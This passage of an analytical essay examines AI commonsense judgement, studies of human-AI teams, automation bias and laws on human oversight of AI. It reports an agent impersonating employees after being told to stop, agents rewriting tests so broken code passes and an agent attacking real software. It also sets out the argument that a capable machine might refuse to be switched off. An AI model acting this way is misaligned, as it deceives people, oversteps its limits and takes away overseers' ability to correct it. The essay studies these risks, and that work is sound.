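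Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this case from incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during another organisation's tests. Anthropic later counted four such incidents. In all four, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The question about the models' judgement is whether they should have noticed signs that what they were told was false.

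An agent can also state a sensible judgement and then act against it, as Claudius did when it accepted the objection to its discounts and soon offered them again. One possible explanation is that a model focuses on an action when asked about it, but in the middle of a job it is mostly processing text about how to finish. Claude Sonnet's launches in Touchent's board game fit this, since they were much rarer when the model's reasoning happened to mention morality. People have the same weakness, and a manager who would advise any colleague to wait until morning before sending an angry email may still send one at night.

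Tests that ask for a recommendation, such as the EuroExec tasks, measure stated judgement. A model can do well on them and still act differently after three days of working towards a target, when the sensible course would mean missing it.

### Three explanations for a bad action

An agent that does something foolish or harmful may have missed the relevant fact. It may have seen the fact and given it too little weight, or it may have been pursuing a different goal from its owner's. A simple model makes the difference clearer. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut whenever

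g > w × h

Here g is what the agent expects to gain by its own standard, h is the harm it expects to cause, and w is the weight it gives to that harm. Suppose a shortcut gains 10 and causes harm of 50. An agent with a weight of 1 refuses. An agent that has missed the harm puts h at 0 and goes ahead. An agent with a weight of 0.1 knows about the harm but counts it as only 5, so it goes ahead too. Another agent gives harm its full weight but cares about a high test score rather than a working product. If it values the score at 100, it also takes the shortcut. Telling these agents about the harm would change only the decision of the one that had missed it.

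The eggs and the attendance policy are plainly cases where the agent missed a fact because it lacked common sense. Sometimes, though, an agent missed a fact because nobody supplied it. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees after a five-minute chat with each about their reading tastes. The agents' rankings of ten books matched the employees' own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. A human assistant might have done no better after the same five-minute chat.

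Giving a fact too little weight is harder to classify. Commonsense judgement includes weighing goals, but most people would call someone who sees the harm and carries on callous rather than lacking in common sense. Mona seems to have done something like this when it wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing officials in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that they would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did it again under another employee's name. Claudius's discounts could be another example, or Claudius may have lost track of its decision to end them.

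An agent can have excellent common sense and still pursue a different goal, as successful fraudsters do. The attack in AISI's test could have come from any of the three causes, since AISI could not say in August whether the agent knew that its target was real. Testers could narrow down the causes by offering the agent a harmless method that works equally well. An agent that knows about the harm and gives it even a little weight should choose that method.

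Agents that cheat at assigned tasks are also often pursuing a different goal from the user's. An agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes has understood what the test checks. But some cheating may be a failure of common sense. An agent told to "make the tests pass" might take the words literally and not realise that the user wants a working program. Asking the agent afterwards whether the user would approve is only a partial check, because it might answer correctly without having considered the question while it was working.

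The same uncertainty would arise in a strategic decision. Suppose an agent prepares a board paper on buying a rival and leaves out the clause that lets the rival's largest customer cancel its contract. The agent may never have found the clause, may have thought it minor, or may have left it out because the chief executive had told it to get the deal approved. The board would receive the same paper in each case. If a director pointed out the clause and asked for a new recommendation, an agent that had merely missed it should change its advice.

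## Delegating strategic decisions to AI

The harm that an AI's poor judgement can do depends partly on how much of a decision people hand over and how easily they can take it back. A director can question a board paper because the agent that wrote it was only giving advice. If the board had authorised the agent to buy the rival, the deal might have closed before anyone asked about the cancellation clause.

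### Degrees of delegation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts without consulting anybody. Four degrees of delegation are enough to describe most strategic decisions: advice, a recommendation that takes effect unless a person vetoes it, action within limits, and action without review.

When an AI system only gives advice, people still supply most of the judgement. Directors who ask it whether to buy a rival have to decide whether that is the right question, notice what the answer leaves out, and weigh the price against goals such as keeping a factory open. They usually have weeks, which is long enough to read the contracts or hire a second adviser. But advice can influence a decision more than people realise. An officer choosing from three targets ranked by software may never consider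 a fourth. James Johnson, writing for CSIS, expects that the line between analysis by machines and decisions by people will blur in military command, partly because of the pressure to act before an enemy does.

With a veto, the recommendation takes effect at a set time unless somebody stops it. The person no longer has to produce a plan, but must recognise the unusual case when it is wrong. A purchasing manager with two days to block a change of supplier can telephone the supplier, but one who receives 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

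Deadlines in combat are even shorter. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its system classified the jet as an incoming missile. A British inquiry found that the soldiers operating the battery had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had time to refuse, but hardly enough to check whether the classification was correct.

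When an agent acts within limits, the owner exercises judgement at the start by setting a budget, a list of permitted actions and the conditions for stopping, and the agent does the rest. The owner has plenty of time to think but has to foresee what could go wrong. Limits work best for harms that are easy to measure in advance. A cap of $50,000 per contract prevents a ruinous purchase, but it doesn't stop an agent from offending the company's largest customer, because that requires no spending.

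When an AI agent acts without review, people choose its goal and later judge from the results whether to let it continue. This may be reasonable for a thousand small advertising decisions a day, because the results arrive quickly and each mistake costs little money. It is harder to justify for a merger, whose results take years to appear, or for a missile strike, which nobody can reverse.

Small decisions can also add up to a strategic one. Suppose an agent moves a little more of a manufacturer's business to the cheapest supplier each month. Every step is within the agent's limits and easy to reverse, but after three years the other suppliers have closed and the manufacturer depends on one company. Nobody had a reason to use a veto because there was never a decision to rely on a single supplier.

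### People and AI deciding together

Advice and vetoes seem attractive because a person and a machine together ought to do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The researchers measured each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

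Combining people and AI reduced performance on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and improved it on creation tasks, such as writing or making images (0.19). There were only 34 comparisons of creation tasks, so that improvement could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

The result depended even more on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used AI systems of equal accuracy on two tasks.

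| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Someone who knows birds can tell when the AI's answer about one looks wrong, while someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when to trust the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, so these results are mostly about people deciding whether to accept a machine's advice.

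The results behind the average vary a lot. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the experiments used older systems that sort cases into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that teams were improving.

A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests otherwise. AI agents searched for experiments with generative AI, such as language models, and extracted the results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples.

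Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That association doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it fits the economists' distinction between prediction and payoff judgement. For example, a board could let an AI system estimate the chance that the rival's largest customer will leave, and decide for itself how much that customer is worth to its own company. In most of the older decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

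Conversation also seems to help. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right. Working with GPT-4o, which got 71% right alone, raised their accuracy by about 24 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, which got only 39% right alone, still raised it by about 16 points. People even improved on questions that the model could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

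The people who worked best with a model were not always those who did best alone. They tended to be good at inferring what the model knew, which made no difference when they worked alone. Inferring what others know and intend is part of commonsense judgement, so this is some evidence that people can use their own judgement to make up for a machine's weaknesses. But the two models tested are old, and every question had a correct answer, unlike a decision about a merger.

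The experiments suggest that a human veto improves strategic decisions only while people remain the better judges, or can at least see which decisions the machine gets wrong. If machines became better at strategy overall, giving people the final say would tend to make decisions worse, as most of the bail judges' overrides did.

### Automation bias and lost skill

People who review a machine's work tend to rely on it too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that usually alerted them to events that needed a response. When the computer missed one, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer.

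Explanations from modern AI systems don't necessarily help people notice when the AI is wrong. Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and its explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. They gained almost entirely by deferring when the AI was right, so their accuracy depended on how often the AI was right. A board that receives an AI agent's finished report is in much the same position, unless it can question the agent.

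Johnson cites research in which people deferred to machines more as a task became more demanding, stressful and urgent. If that pattern holds, a human veto is least reliable in a crisis, when a wrong recommendation can do the most harm. But people can also defer too little, as most of the bail judges and the crew of the *Vincennes* did. Telling people to trust machines less would therefore reduce mistakes from deferring too much but increase mistakes from deferring too little.

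A reviewer is also less useful if they have the same blind spots as the system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that people and AI may make related errors because both rely on the same literature, data and assumptions. Suppose an AI system overlooks a serious flaw in 5% of its plans, and an independent reviewer misses 20% of those flaws. Then 1% of plans have a serious flaw that both miss. If the reviewer learned the business from the same reports as the system and misses 80% of them, the figure is 4%, only slightly lower than the 5% without a review.

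Even a good reviewer may get worse with time. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

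In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, even though routine work is how people learn to handle difficult ones. Yahnite (2026) makes a similar point about sales departments in *AI cannot take responsibility for bad leadership*, and argues that AI is taking over the junior jobs in which future directors learn how customers think. Yahnite gives no measurements to support this opinion and, as a seller of sales-leadership services, has a commercial interest in human expertise.

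Nobody has shown a comparable loss of skill among strategists, and it would be hard to detect. Strategists get much of their practice from smaller decisions, which companies are likely to delegate first. Delegation may bring other losses too. Harford cites research by Tetlock and colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments made people less politically polarised, a benefit that a cabinet would miss if it got its forecasts from an AI system.

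### Incomplete instructions

An agent's instructions matter more when it does more without review. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare instructions for an AI system to a contract. Economists have long argued that no contract can cover every situation, because the parties can't foresee them all, and those they do foresee may cost too much to describe or be impossible to prove in court.

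Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. Its designers didn't anticipate a vase in its path, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker would walk around it, although the employment contract doesn't mention vases, because the worker knows that the employer would object and that other people, and perhaps a court, would agree with the employer. Shared norms fill the gaps in the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that better instructions will never be enough, and that an AI system also needs a way to learn and apply the norms that people use to fill such gaps.

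The same thing can happen with a strategic instruction. Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 orders a month and delivers 600 of them late. The board tells an agent to bring late deliveries below 2% without raising costs. The agent finds that 1,500 orders go to remote areas and that 500 of these arrive late, so it stops accepting orders from those areas. Only 100 of the remaining 8,500 orders are late, which is 1.2%, and costs fall too. But the board wanted fewer late deliveries because lateness was driving customers away, and the agent has turned away 15% of the orders.

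If the board forbids the agent to refuse orders, the agent might promise remote customers delivery within 60 days, so that almost nothing counts as late. If the board also limits delivery times, the agent could charge remote customers so much that they stop ordering. Each new rule closes one gap, but a capable agent can search for the next one faster than the board can. Yahnite expects a similar problem in sales, where one company's AI agent may book a meeting with another's and two people arrive at an appointment that neither wanted.

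People also follow the letter of an instruction without serving its purpose. In the 2000s the British government told English hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) described hospitals that kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of meeting the target. The managers had the common sense to know what the target was for, but their careers depended on meeting it.

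An agent's odd solution therefore doesn't prove that it misunderstood the purpose. Current language models know that nobody wants a broken vase, and most would say that abandoning 1,500 customers is a poor way to please customers. The doubt is whether they apply this knowledge in the middle of a job, which Claudius often failed to do. One partial remedy is to give the agent the purpose along with the target, and require it to ask before it does anything that would surprise the board. But recognising what would surprise the board also takes commonsense judgement.

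### Whether a lasting gap would keep people safe

Some would find it reassuring if machines kept improving at programming, science and persuasion but never acquired good commonsense judgement, because people would still be needed. An agent with poor judgement would propose plans that people could recognise as odd, and it would depend on people whenever the situation changed. It might also be bad at deceiving them, since that requires a good understanding of what they know and expect.

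A skilled machine that lacks commonsense judgement may be more dangerous than one that has it, because it would pursue incomplete instructions effectively. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed mathematically how pursuing an incomplete goal can cause harm. In their model, people care about several things that compete for the same resources, but the machine's goal includes only some of them. Under fairly general conditions, a machine that pursues its goal far enough makes people worse off than they were at the start.

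A simple case has a company with 100 units of effort to divide between speed (s) and reliability (r). Each extra unit spent on either helps less than the one before, so the value to the company is

value = √s + √r

The company starts with 20 units on speed and 80 on reliability, for a value of about 13.4. It tells a machine to increase speed. A weak machine moves 30 units, leaving 50 on each, and the value rises to 14.1. A stronger machine moves all 80 units to speed, and the value falls to 10. The same instruction was good for the company at first but became harmful because the stronger machine was better able to carry it out.

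The reassuring view holds when people see what a machine is doing before it does damage. The staff of the Stockholm café could tell Mona that eggs would explode in the oven, because the eggs were in front of them and someone had to cook them. But in the British AI Security Institute's test, an agent that showed poor judgement in deciding to attack a stranger's software project still carried out the attack skilfully.

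The risk also depends on which part of judgement an AI system lacks. A system that can't work out what other people believe will find it hard to mislead a supervisor, which offers some protection. That protection is absent if the system understands people well but gives no weight to goals left out of its instructions. Language models already pass many tests of inferring what people think, while the crisis games and business simulations mainly raised doubts about how they weigh goals. The second, more worrying case is therefore more likely, although the tests are too indirect to establish this.

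A lasting gap in commonsense judgement also protects people only if they keep making the strategic decisions themselves. If an AI agent costs a hundredth as much as a manager and does well in ordinary weeks, a company has a strong incentive to replace the manager long before the agent can handle an extraordinary week.

### Reasons for human control if the gap closes

If AI systems came to judge as well as the best people, skill would no longer be a reason to keep humans in control, and the evidence on teams suggests it might become a reason not to. There would still be other reasons for human control.

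One reason to have people make strategic decisions is accountability. A chief executive who makes a reckless purchase can lose their job, and shareholders can sue the directors. As far as anyone knows, nobody can punish a language model in a way that matters to it. But accountability doesn't require a person to make every decision. The law could make the company that runs an agent pay for any harm the agent does, much as employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes. Yahnite proposes that boards name a human owner for every important AI project, which would also leave someone responsible without having that person decide each case.

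Naming a person as accountable for an AI system's decisions may not give that person any real control over them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little power to prevent it. A manager who approves 200 recommendations a day would be in that position. Holding someone accountable is fair only if they have the information, time and authority to reject a recommendation.

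Legitimacy, or who has the standing to decide, is a separate question from who has the best judgement. An elected government can decide to raise taxes or go to war because citizens gave it that authority and can take it away. An AI system would not gain the same right by being wiser, just as a brilliant economist may not set taxes without being elected.

But citizens often delegate decisions legitimately. Many parliaments let an independent central bank set interest rates because they expect it to do this better than politicians facing an election. Parliament sets the bank's goal, the bank explains its decisions in public, and parliament can change the law. An AI system could in principle work under similar terms. The comparison fails if people become unable to follow the explanations or to manage without the system, because they would still have the right to take the power back but could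 not realistically use it. Harford also cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz's warning that forecasts can be a way of controlling people as well as predicting them. That would be a concern if governments acted on forecasts supplied by a few companies.

The remaining reason is that people can't be sure what a system is trying to do. An agent that shares its owner's goals and one that only behaves well while the stakes are low will have the same record until the stakes rise. Suppose that an agent's decisions are worth $2 million more on average than those of a company's managers, but that there is a 1% chance that it has a different goal and will cost the company $500 million. Delegation then loses about $3 million on average:

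0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 500 = −3.02

Suppose human review costs $0.5 million per decision and would stop 80% of such disasters. Delegation with review then gains about $0.5 million on average. If review would stop only 40% of them, delegation loses about $1.5 million on average, and the company should leave the decision to its managers. Delegation with review is profitable only if review would stop more than about 70%. Review can therefore be worth having even when the reviewers are worse strategists than the machine, but they need to be good at recognising a harmful plan. The 1% is the least reliable number here, since nobody knows how to measure it well.

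Uncertainty can also give a machine that aims to help people a reason to accept human control. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a robot whose goal is to benefit its owner but which is unsure what the owner wants. Suppose it is considering an action with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −8. If it acts without allowing the owner to intervene, the average result is 2.8. If it lets the owner switch it off whenever the action would be bad, the average is 0.6 × 10, or 6, so leaving the switch alone serves the robot's own goal better.

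This reason weakens as the owner's judgement gets worse compared with the robot's. If the owner makes the wrong choice in 30% of cases, letting the owner decide is still worth 3.24 on average. Once the owner is wrong more than about 35% of the time, ignoring the switch does more good on average. A well-meaning machine with better judgement than its owner might therefore conclude that it should not let itself be stopped. So people who want to keep control as machines' judgement catches up with their own can't rely on a machine that accepts human control only when it calculates that such control is useful.

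### Laws and official positions

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirement for human oversight, which applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software for sorting job applications, scoring loan applicants, and keeping transport and other critical infrastructure safe.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Its strictest rule is for systems that identify people from features such as their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match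 before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. A bank could train its staff about the bias and still give them too little time, such as two minutes per loan, to check the AI's recommendations. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses too much on developers and too little on how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. It also predicts that the Act's awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce.

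These rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law published in July postponed them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. Cuatrecasas adds that companies may keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

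Most strategic decisions fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Using AI to decide whether to buy a rival company is not on the list of high-risk uses, though using it to choose which employees to dismiss afterwards would be. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every strike. A commander may satisfy it by deciding in advance where a weapon can operate, for how long and against which targets, then letting it act within those limits. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and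 again before the armed forces use them.

In November 2026 the United States and China appeared to agree on a broader principle. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people "should always be involved" in military decisions made by "SI" (super intelligence), the Trump administration's name for AI.

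"Involved" could describe an officer who chooses each target or one who switched the system on a week earlier. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, recounts that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi reached a narrower but clearer understanding, affirming that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

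### The dispute among AI companies

The same month, the heads of several AI companies argued over whether people should hand decisions to AI at all. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that society should turn some life-critical decisions over to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its models not to undermine oversight.

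Supporters of delegating strategic decisions to AI point to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. The argument is good for driving, because Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, which provides plenty of data, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. It is much weaker for strategic decisions, which are too rare to produce such statistics and have no agreed measure of success.

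Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei answered that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its original report.

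Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" without changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. All these executives sell systems that do more and more work without supervision and have commercial reasons to sound reassuring, so their statements are weak evidence of how much control people will keep.

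The stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. According to Mills, Amodei has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, which is the legitimacy argument plainly stated. Amodei distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task end to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Strategic decisions don't fit neatly into either category. Closing a factory is a task for the company that owns it, but if half the families in a town work there, the company is also deciding how people will live.
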